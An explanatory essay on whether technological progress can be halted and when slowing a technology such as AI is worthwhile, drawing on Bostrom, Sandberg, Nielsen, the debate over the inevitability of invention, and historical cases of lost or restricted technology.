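# Can technological progress be halted, and when is slowing a technology worth it?

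## What pausing, reversing, slowing and steering technology mean

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people know how to make and do. It has made most people richer and healthier, but it has also produced weapons that could kill most of them, and people have long proposed restraining it. Many writers on humanity's long-term future think technological progress as a whole is unlikely to halt or reverse without a catastrophe. They argue that people who fear dangerous inventions would do better to influence which technologies arrive first. These writers often also accept that slowing one dangerous technology can be possible and right.

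That view answers two separate questions, whether anyone can stop progress and whether stopping it would be good. Someone may believe that a halt would save the world but that nobody could bring it about, or that a world government could impose one but would do great harm by doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who shaped much of this debate, has worked on both questions. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, reasoned mostly from what bans can and cannot achieve. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first asks when AI far beyond human ability should arrive, as if someone could simply set the date, and only then considers what might go wrong when real governments try to delay it.

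A ban can also work partially, and it can be worth having even if some people violate it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares bans to the locks on his house, which are useful even though they would not stop a determined burglar. How many violations are tolerable depends on how much damage one violator can do. In Bostrom's examples from 2002, imperfect regulation may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild.

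### How the proposals differ

A few terms need fixed meanings, since everyday usage blurs them.

- Halt: an end to technological progress across all or nearly all fields, worldwide and lasting.
- Reversal: the loss or abandonment of technological capabilities that already exist.
- Slowdown: a lower rate of progress in a field, without stopping it.
- Pause: a temporary stop in one field, after which work resumes by default.
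- Moratorium: a stop in one field that stays in force until someone decides to lift it.
- Permanent ban: a stop in one field with no provision for lifting it.
- Steering, or differential technology development: bringing protective technologies forward and holding dangerous ones back, so that protection arrives first.

Only a halt to technological progress has to cover every technology. Pausing, reversing, slowing and steering can each apply to a single field, though people define the scope of a field very differently. In AI, Bostrom reports that the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord favours a much narrower moratorium on superintelligence. An argument that the global ban is unenforceable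 may have little force against this moratorium.

A pause ends unless the people who want to prolong it win a new decision, while a moratorium continues until the people who want to resume win one. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would have unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Strictly speaking, then, they propose a moratorium, though almost everyone calls it a ban. A legislature also cannot be sure of getting the duration it chose. One of Bostrom's worries is that repeated extensions could turn a pause into a "de facto permaban" without anyone formally making it permanent.

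Proposals also differ in the stage at which they intervene. Research finds out how something works, development turns the finding into a usable product, and deployment puts the product into general use. Bostrom's 2026 analysis depends on separating the last two. He treats the time until a powerful AI system is ready and the time its owners then wait before releasing it as distinct choices. He drew a similar distinction in his older discussion of nanotechnology. He thought regulation need not forbid an "assembler", a hypothetical machine that could build almost anything atom by atom, provided that the rules temporarily limited its uses and came with thorough monitoring.

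How easily a ban can be enforced also depends on the stage it targets. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews many attempted bans and finds that research and commercial sale are easier to suppress than the technology itself. Researchers mostly work in the open, inside organisations that try to obey the law, and they need funding and a good reputation. Businesses want to avoid lawsuits. Criminals who make illegal drugs lack these incentives to stop. Drug prohibition seems to have drastically cut scientific research on the drugs, while production and use stayed widespread.

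Finally, the aim may be to stop a technology, to slow it or to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. A technology can still advance quickly after being slowed. Rodriguez and Cox introduce a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast about a plan for slowing AI in which economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would hold paid work by the mid-2030s. They say this slowdown would feel faster than any period in human history. Steering includes slowing, because half of its definition is holding dangerous technologies back. Sandberg calls that half the "negative" approach and thinks the "positive" half, speeding up protective technologies, deserves more study. A government could therefore pause one field as part of a steering policy, and people who choose between "pausing" and "steering" are often choosing which to emphasize.

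### Human cloning as a test case

To clone a mammal, a biologist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell from the animal to be copied. The biologist can then implant the resulting embryo in a womb, which is called reproductive cloning, or keep it in the laboratory as a source of stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. After researchers produced Dolly the sheep in this way, most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning. Sandberg thinks the restriction has worked simply because very few people want the technology.

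Whether cloning can be stopped, and whether it should be, depends on what the ban covers. Experience since the cloning of Dolly the sheep suggests that a ban on reproductive cloning alone can hold with little loss. A ban on every use of cloned human embryos would also cover work that medical researchers and patients want, so both the resistance and the loss would be greater. Halting technology in general would prevent human cloning too, but hardly anyone would think that worthwhile.

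How long human cloning should be halted depends on the objection to it. If the objection is that the procedure is too dangerous for the child, a moratorium fits well, because a regulator can lift it when the evidence from animals improves. A five-year pause fits less well, because work would resume on schedule even if the evidence hadn't improved. Only a permanent ban would satisfy people who think cloning a person is wrong in itself.

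A rule at the deployment stage would forbid clinics from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo but allow laboratory work. Medical research could continue, but the technique would also get better and cheaper, making the rule more tempting to break. A rule at the research stage would avoid that problem at the expense of the medical research.

American policy on embryo research is an example of slowing. The Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996 barred federal money from research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. According to Sandberg, privately funded work continued, and some US states put in their own money to keep researchers from moving abroad. The amendment slowed the field and reduced its funding but did not end it. Steering would have meant, for example, funding methods of making stem cells from adult tissue, to weaken the medical reason for creating cloned embryos before anyone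 had perfected the technique. Any of these policies could fail while the others worked, so the claim that "cloning can't be stopped" leaves unclear which of them would fail.

### Hazard rates, state risks and transition risks

Whether a stop would be good depends heavily on how it changes the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This risk is measured by the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For example, a person's hazard of dying at ninety is high, but it applies only to people who have reached ninety.

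A state risk is a danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, uses the standard example of asteroids. Until we can deflect large asteroids, each passing year adds to the chance that one will have hit Earth. A transition risk is a danger that comes from the step to a new technology. If humanity is going to build a machine much more intelligent than itself, waiting ten years first reduces the risk of losing control of it only if someone uses those years to make the step safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that Bostrom called this "step risk" in his book *Superintelligence*, while Ord uses "transition risk".

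Bostrom illustrates these two kinds of risk with a heart patient considering bypass surgery. Each day without the operation adds a small chance of death, while the operation carries a much larger chance, but only once. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon is on the way, but only as long as it reduces the risk of the surgery by more than it adds to the risk from the disease.

State risks thus give a reason, other things equal, to leave the dangerous state soon, while transition risks give no general reason for or against delay. The EA Forum entry also links state risks with natural dangers and transition risks with man-made ones, but this is only roughly true. Nuclear weapons are man-made, yet the danger from existing arsenals accumulates each year, like the danger from asteroids. Many technologies bring both kinds of risk, first when they are introduced and then for as long as people live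 with them.

To turn a hazard rate into a probability, one first adds it up over the whole period. The total is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of at least one catastrophe in the period is then

P = 1 − exp(−H).

The formula comes from dividing the period into many short intervals and multiplying the chances of surviving each one. Each chance is one minus a tiny hazard, and as the intervals shrink, the product approaches exp(−H). If the hazard is, for illustration, 0.2% a year for a century, H is 0.2 and P is about 18%. P is below 20% because the hazard in later years matters only if the world has survived the earlier ones. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) uses the same conversion in its model of technological growth and survival.

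A transition risk can be added to the same sum. On a graph of hazard against time, a constant state risk is a flat line and a transition risk is a sudden spike, which *Survivorship curves and existential risk* calls an "impulse of hazard". A step that carries a 10% chance of catastrophe adds about 0.105 to H. If that step falls within the century just described and the yearly hazard stays the same, H totals 0.305, which corresponds to a probability of about 26%. People who compare a risky step with a long wait usually work with H because cumulative hazards can simply be added, unlike probabilities.

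### Where the debate came from

People steered technology long before the practice had a name. Sandberg traces it to the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of how to defend a city, aiming to make aggressive war impractical.

The modern argument about limits took off in 1972 with *The Limits to Growth*, a study that the Club of Rome, an international association of scientists, officials and business people, had requested from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team began work in the summer of 1970 and, according to the Club, fed data on population, agricultural production, industrial output, resource depletion and pollution into a computer model of the world. *The Limits to Growth* concluded that if the trends continued, the planet would reach its limits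 within a hundred years, and that the most probable result would be a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity.

*The Limits to Growth* proposed an "equilibrium state" in which only population and capital had to stay constant. Technological advance would be "both necessary and welcome" there, and the team hoped for better recycling, longer-lasting products, solar energy, natural pest control, medical advances and better contraceptives. They also answered the worry that invention would dry up without growth. Few key inventions, they argued, came from people struggling to survive, and the first genetic experiments took place in the peace of a monastery. The book belongs to the history of the debate because it made deliberately ending one kind of growth a respectable subject, but the growth it sought to end was in population and industrial plant, not technology.

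In a 2000 essay for the magazine *Wired*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations, but Joy feared that these newer technologies would need little beyond information, which anyone can copy, and that their products might reproduce themselves. He rejected settling other planets as a solution because it would leave most people behind. He also rejected defensive shields, which seemed to him about as dangerous as the threats, since a nanotechnological "immune system" for the Earth might attack living things.

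Joy's proposal falls well short of a halt, because it covers only parts of three fields. But it intervenes at the earliest stage, research, and sets no date for resuming. He cited as precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons and the international conventions against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He conceded that verification would be harder this time. The new fields were more commercial than military, so inspectors would need access to companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would weaken the protection of privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would also have to be willing to report their colleagues.

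Bostrom's 2002 paper gave a different answer. He wrote that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. (He later put forward the broader "technological completion conjecture", which holds that every important capability that can be obtained will be, unless research effectively ceases.) But he thought people can influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* describes the idea as originally an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. Some technologies raise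 risk and others lower it, so slowing them all would also delay the ones that protect us.

Even so, Bostrom did not rule out stopping a technology. In the same paper, he defended using force, as a last resort, against a country that refuses to regulate assemblers when dangerous self-copying machines are easier to build than defences against them. This would impose a moratorium to keep the technology from spreading until reliable countermeasures were in place.

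Nielsen thinks the paper dismissed ordinary bans too quickly, and he doubts that commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology. Opposition to nuclear power never ended the industry, but he thinks it's plausible that this opposition stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. One could reply that Bostrom's claim still holds because those designs lacked large commercial potential. Nielsen answers that public sentiment partly determined how much potential they had.

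## Why a deliberate halt to all technology is thought implausible

People who say that nobody could deliberately halt technology usually make one of two claims. The first, which Bostrom called the technological completion conjecture, is a prediction about what research will eventually produce if it continues. The second is that nobody could enforce a halt, because too many people are able to invent things and too many would profit by carrying on while everyone else stopped. Only the second claim gives a reason to expect that research will continue.

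### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He used the same wording in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014).

A capability here is something people can do, such as flying, and a technology is one means of doing it. The conjecture can therefore hold even if nobody ever builds certain machines, as long as people can get the same result another way. A technology counts as possible if physical law and the available materials permit it. Obtaining a capability is also different from using it, so a world in which biologists know how to clone a person but never do so would fit the conjecture.

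Many people repeat the conjecture without the words "important" and "basic". EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, for example, covers all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Taken literally, that version is almost certainly false. Sandberg observes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while any civilisation has limited matter and time, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this objection uninteresting, and is instead interested in whether an advanced civilisation could get any significant capability that someone in it wanted.

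Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the piles rise first, but if you keep pouring, the box fills up. He says people may still reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general knowledge and instruments may improve until even a tiny effort is enough. Charles Babbage's mechanical calculators, which Sandberg mentions, illustrate the indirect route. Babbage began designing them in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of one by 1991, but electronic computers had long since taken over the work.

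The conjecture could still be wrong. Some possible capability might be too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop some important technology within their reach, even though research continued elsewhere. Bostrom accepts that someone could find the general idea plausible and still look for exceptions.

The conjecture applies only if research continues, so it can't show that research will continue. Arguing that progress can't be halted because whatever can be invented will be invented therefore assumes the conclusion. The conjecture counts more heavily against a permanent ban on one important technology while research continues everywhere else, since progress in neighbouring fields would keep making the banned capability easier to reach.

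### The argument from enforcement

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a risky field. Scientists reply that this is futile, because the more powerful the capabilities a field promises, the surer we can be that somebody, somewhere, will pursue them. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject on the EA Forum, treats this reply and the completion conjecture as the same thing. But the scientists are making a claim about motives, which the conjecture lacks. Spelled out and applied to technology as a whole, their argument needs four premises:

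- Many independent actors are able to innovate.
- Each of them gains by continuing while the others stop.
- No ban is watertight.
- A halt must hold everywhere and indefinitely.

If these premises are all true, someone will eventually break any halt, and others will have reason to follow. The last premise is true by definition, since a stop that lapses or covers only some countries is not a halt. The others are matters of degree, so the argument can show that a halt is improbable but not that it is impossible.

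### How many people could make the same invention

The classic evidence that innovators are replaceable is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, for example, and Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). A singleton is a discovery that only one person makes. If Merton was right, persuading one inventor to stop achieves little.

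However, a list of striking cases doesn't show how common independent discovery is. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk per project was about 2.5%. A later study of protein structures, where a central databank records work before publication, found independent discovery in 2.9% of cases. For American patents, the figure was about 0.02%.

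If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that someone else will publish it is 2–3% a year, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67%. New Things Under the Sun warns that the yearly chance may not stay constant and that important ideas may differ from ordinary ones. Independent discovery seems relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and these are the ideas that matter most for a ban.

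In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for discoveries made independently more than once. They counted papers as equivalent breakthroughs if the papers independently displaced the same older reference, meaning that later authors cited them instead. The results supported Merton's core claim that breakthroughs come from their historical context more than from individual genius. But two papers could displace the same older work without containing the same idea, so this method may overcount repeated discoveries. A few discoveries also had very many discoverers. Merton's statistical model, which treats discoveries as independent chance events, doesn't produce that pattern.

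Wars can cut researchers off from one another's work. After the First World War broke out, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem related to work that Soviet scientists had already done in depth. Evidently, an idea that is ready to be discovered won't necessarily be discovered soon.

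People tend to forget that Merton himself thought a discovery was inevitable only if enough competent people worked on the problem. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders cut the number working on a problem far enough, he wrote, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He was warning governments against cutting "wasteful" duplication, but anyone who wants to delay a technology could use the same reasoning.

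Some technologies also have far fewer capable producers than a list of inventions made independently by several people would suggest. Nielsen gives the example of the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the advanced machines that print the circuits on computer chips. The United States used that position to restrict China's access to the machines. Nielsen doesn't doubt that others could copy them, but he thinks it might take well over a decade.

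All of this matters a great deal for a ban on one technology, but much less for a general halt. A ban on one technology holds as long as the few people able to make it refrain, whereas any useful improvement by anyone, in any field, would break a general halt. Even if every invention in history had been a singleton, millions of people would still be able to invent something.

### Why people would carry on

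*Differential technological development* reproduces a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom explains the incentive. He describes a technology that gives a small benefit to whoever develops it but imposes a larger total harm on everyone. Suppose there are 20 countries, the developer gains 5 units, and every country, including the developer, loses 1. The world is then 15 units worse off.

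A selfish government develops the technology whatever it expects the others to do. If they refrain, it gets 4 instead of 0, and if one of them develops the technology, it gets 4 instead of −1. (This assumes that a second developer adds no further harm and still gains the full 5.) An altruistic government would refrain if it thought the decision was its alone. But if it is convinced that someone else will go ahead, it will expect the harm regardless and may decide to take the benefit.

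He also notices that scientists hardly ever raise the futility objection when someone offers them more money, even though extra funding is as pointless as a cut if researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway. This suggests that self-interest explains some of the objection's popularity. But the payoffs above would also explain the double standard, since a country can want the benefit of being the developer even if it can't change what the world ends up with.

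People may break a ban even if they care only about the common good. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called one reason for this the "unilateralist's curse". If several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement of whether the step would do good, the step happens if even the most optimistic of them favours it. Suppose resuming some line of research has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate of this value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the research worthwhile. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is 58% with five actors and 97% with 20. The danger shrinks if the actors compare their evidence before any of them acts, because the average of their estimates is much less likely to be badly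 wrong than the most optimistic one.

How much anyone gains by continuing depends on the technology. Hardly anyone wants to clone a person, for example, but a general halt would require every government, company and hospital to give up the gains from further progress in medicine, energy, farming and weapons all at once. It could also make cheating more advantageous than usual, since a country that secretly kept improving its weapons while its rivals stood still would pull further ahead each year. However, a country cheating alone would lose the ideas and components it now gets from abroad, so it would progress more slowly than the world does today.

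### What a leaky ban achieves

After reviewing bans and restrictions on technologies as different as margarine and nuclear weapons, Sandberg concludes that none was fully effective. Bans are more likely to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it or have much incentive to develop it, or when a single body decides and enforces. A ban on all innovation would do badly on all three counts, because a good deal of innovation needs only a workshop or a computer, almost everyone wants some of it, and enforcement would depend on nearly 200 governments unless a world authority took over.

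A ban can be likely to fail within a decade even if each actor is very unlikely to break it in a given year. Suppose 20 actors could break a ban, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so each year. The probability that the ban lasts one year is 0.99^20, or about 82%, and the probability that it lasts ten years is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of a first breach in any year is therefore about 18%, and the average wait is one divided by that chance, or about 5.5 years. Such a ban would delay the technology but not halt it.

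The results change a lot with the number of actors and the strength of the temptation:

| Capable actors | Yearly chance that each breaks the ban | Average wait for the first breach | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 1.2 years | 2 in a billion | practically zero |
| 20 | 1% | 5.5 years | 13% | 2 in a billion |
| 5 | 1% | 20 years | 61% | 0.7% |
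| 20 | 0.1% | 50 years | 82% | 14% |

If each of the 20 actors were ten times less likely to cheat, the ban would cause a delay of about half a century instead of a few years, which could be extremely valuable. But it would still have only a 14% chance of lasting 100 years. For a 50% chance, each actor's yearly probability of cheating would have to fall to about 1 in 2,900. A halt to all technology would have to last much longer than a century, and far more than 20 people would be able to break it.

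Assuming that the actors behave independently is probably too pessimistic. A war or a sudden discovery might tempt many of them at once, and the same treaty or taboo might restrain them all. Breaches would then come in clusters with longer gaps between them. In the extreme case, where all 20 actors would break the ban in the same years and no others, the average wait would be 100 years. The yearly chance might also rise over time if general progress made the banned work easier, as Bostrom's picture of the sand suggests, or fall if people grew used to living without the technology.

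A ban can survive a first breach. One breach may end a ban on self-copying machines, but if a laboratory makes an unlicensed drug, the police can close it and the ban continues. A general halt is more like the drug ban, since one illegal workshop would not restart technological progress. The halt would collapse once breaches came faster than enforcers could deal with them. This seems likely over a long enough period, because each violator who prospered would give others a reason to do the same.

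A ban may also keep delaying a technology even after someone breaks it, because that person or group has to do alone, and perhaps in secret, work that a whole field would otherwise have shared.

### Imperfect locks and public attitudes

The example supports Nielsen's comparison of bans to the locks on a house. Someone who rejects a ban because it will eventually fail ignores the years before it does. This is a good reply to people who dismiss bans on single technologies, but it doesn't help the case for a general halt, which would have to be permanent.

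Nielsen claims that a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment, as he thinks it did with nuclear power. This challenges the premise that actors gain by continuing, because hostile public opinion would lower the 1% in the example above.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job at a similar price. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They accept that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but they don't think people can forgo it.

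Drago answers in *Technocalvinism* that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy couldn't compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors supported it through its unprofitable years. If he is right, even a technology that looks irreplaceable today might lose its appeal later.

Neither reply shows that a general halt is plausible. People can turn against nuclear reactors and still want cheap electricity, and a substitute for a dangerous technology is itself a new technology. Public attitudes could sustain a general halt only if people in every country with capable engineers also turned against better medicines and cheaper food.

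### Does technology have only one path?

Path dependence means that early choices limit later ones, as when the first product in a market sets a standard that rivals can't replace. Sandberg says the completion conjecture is in a sense a denial of path dependence over the very long run. He adds that most research on path dependence covers fairly short periods, so it offers little evidence about the whole span of history that interests Bostrom.

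Barnett and colleagues make the bolder claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They argue that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and the number zero after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

Drago replies that the Aztecs had wheels on children's toys but not on carts. He doesn't think the lack of draught animals explains this well, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. His other examples include an astronomical computer built by the ancient Greeks in the second century BC, which was unmatched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, lists more inventions that apparently could have come much earlier. Small paper lanterns were flying on hot air before AD 200,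 but balloons did not carry people until 1783, and wheeled luggage did not appear until the 1970s.

These cases seriously weaken the idea that inventions appear promptly and in a fixed order once they become possible. They don't refute the completion conjecture, which sets no deadline. Drago objects that a prediction with no deadline can never be proven false, and that people can always dismiss an undeveloped technology as unimportant. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the conjecture to predict the next few decades. In practice, a society that puts off an invention for 1,500 years has had a great deal of control over its technology.

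But path dependence does not support the idea of a general halt, because a society on a different path still develops technology. Bostrom comes closest to an exception when he allows that if history ran again, there might be no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions. That would still be progress, though it suggests that fast progress may not be guaranteed.

### Whether belief in inevitability fulfils itself

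Drago's title compares technological determinism to the theologian John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He accuses Mechanize of using inevitability to excuse people from responsibility for what they build and to recruit them to build it. The company's essay does end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks people who really believed an outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it, and he notes that Marx called revolution a law of history while writing a pamphlet to bring it about.

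The charge of inconsistency doesn't quite work. Barnett and colleagues believe that full automation is inevitable and that it would be better to have it sooner, which gives them a good reason to work for it. The charge that the belief is self-fulfilling is stronger. In the example of the 20 countries, the altruistic government develops the harmful technology only because it expects someone else to do so. If all 20 governments were altruistic but each expected another to develop the technology, they could bring about an outcome that none of them wanted and that they could have avoided by trusting one another.

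If people stopped believing that technological progress is inevitable, it could therefore matter a lot where a technology depends on a few conscientious people. Drago thinks this is true of advanced AI, because so few researchers can advance it. The change of belief would have much less effect on technology as a whole. Most inventors want to make money, cure someone or solve a problem they have, and they would still have those reasons if they no longer thought progress was inevitable.

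*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* raises a more fundamental objection. Kulveit concedes that humanity doesn't currently act as a well-coordinated agent, but he thinks it may be becoming one, and that a civilisation with intentions of its own could choose which technologies to develop. This threatens the argument that a general halt is implausible, which depends on actors staying independent. Bostrom thinks civilisation is less likely to remain at one level of technology the longer the period considered, but he allows that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance might keep it there. A civilisation that could coordinate so well could also stop only the dangerous technologies, so it would need some further reason to stop them all.

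## What could make progress stop: collapse, stagnation or a world authority

The technological completion conjecture assumes that research continues, but research could end even if the world's almost 200 governments never agreed to end it. A catastrophe could destroy the societies that do the research. Discoveries could become so difficult, or researchers so few, that progress gradually stops. Or a single authority could grow strong enough to forbid research everywhere, leaving no independent actors to break the ban.

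### How societies have lost technologies

The best-known example of technological loss is Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed spears. Bone tools became rarer over time. One site had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Soon after that, bone tools disappeared.

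Henrich explains the loss with a model in which N learners each try to copy the most skilled person in the population. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. But copies vary, by an amount β, and a few lucky learners surpass their teacher. In each generation, average skill changes by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many people to find the best among. Skill declines if N is below exp(α/β − 0.577). Henrich puts the number of suitable learners in Tasmania at about 800. A craft with α/β = 7 needs about 620 learners, so it would survive there, but a harder craft with α/β = 8 needs about 1,670 and would decay. This would explain why Tasmanian stone tools gradually improved while more complicated equipment vanished.

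Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that bone points are the only artefacts we know the Tasmanians stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and bark canoes, though Henrich calls the canoes crude and Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy. The critics also doubt that everyone copied the best craftsman, since children in small societies seem to learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had shown that his threshold stays the same even if most learning is from parents, but only if people otherwise seek out the most skilled person. If they copy whatever is most common, population size has no effect.

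Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported population size. The link looks stronger among farming and herding peoples. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 such groups and found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many tools they had and 39% in how many parts the tools had. But larger societies also have more specialists, who could produce the same pattern. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes a laboratory experiment in which successive groups of participants made paper planes. The planes improved when each participant could learn from one predecessor, but not when each could learn from two or four, perhaps because people struggled to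 keep track of so many designs. This short experiment is weak evidence about crafts that take years to learn.

Who is right matters little to the prospect of a worldwide halt. If Henrich is right, the Tasmanians lost technologies because they were few and isolated, while people 200 km away kept them. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, accept the Tasmanian effect but argue that large populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose a technology by chance. Writing and surviving machines also make copying more accurate, which lowers α. If the critics are right, a few thousand people lost very little in 10,000 years of isolation.

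Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up a weapon on purpose, but it kept its guns and only slowed their development. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, local smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades warlords were using thousands of them. After the Tokugawa family unified the country, its government restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths and ordered few guns. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) presents this as a return to the sword, but later historians, including David Howell, found that villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from boar and deer, and lords kept guns in their armouries. Gun design nearly stopped improving because a country at peace had little use for better guns. This slowdown depended on the absence of foreign rivals. American warships arrived in 1853, and 15 years later Japanese armies were fighting a civil war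 with imported rifles.

### Recovery after a global collapse

A catastrophe would end technological progress permanently only if it struck everywhere and the survivors either died out or never rebuilt. In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether survivors would die out. She thinks extinction within a generation would be very unlikely after a disaster that killed 90% of people, and fairly unlikely even after one that killed 99.99% and left 800,000 alive. In her view, extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

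Her main reason is that survivors would be scattered, so a drought or epidemic that destroyed one group would spare others. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it would be 45%, but groups that large are unlikely to each face such high odds of dying out. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence, and a long global winter or a lingering engineered disease could threaten every group at once.

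In a companion draft, Rodriguez asks whether the survivors would regain modern technology. Farming arose independently in several regions once the climate had become warm and stable, so she expects people would develop it again. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Once British methods could spread around the world, nobody else had the chance to industrialise independently, so the single case doesn't show that industrialisation is improbable.

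Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years. She compares these times with the risk of natural extinction, which she puts at 1 in 870,000 a year, and concludes that the chance of recovery is between 97% and 99.99%. But this calculation estimates only how likely humanity is to survive that long, and assumes that survivors would eventually industrialise.

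Her most pessimistic reading of history implies an average wait of 90,000 years for an industrial revolution. By the same method, the probability that people industrialise before going extinct from natural causes would still be about 90%. She warns that the draft is old and parts of it are probably wrong. She now thinks lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

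Ord reaches a similar conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020). He points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans without ending European civilisation. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), also expects that humanity would recover, but he worries about coal. Industrial societies have already burnt much of the easily reached coal, and survivors might need what is left to industrialise again, so leaving some of it in the ground would be a form of insurance.

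A collapse therefore seems more likely to interrupt progress than to end it. But the interruption could last longer than recorded history, and the people who emerged from it might have very different values from ours.

### Running out of ideas or researchers

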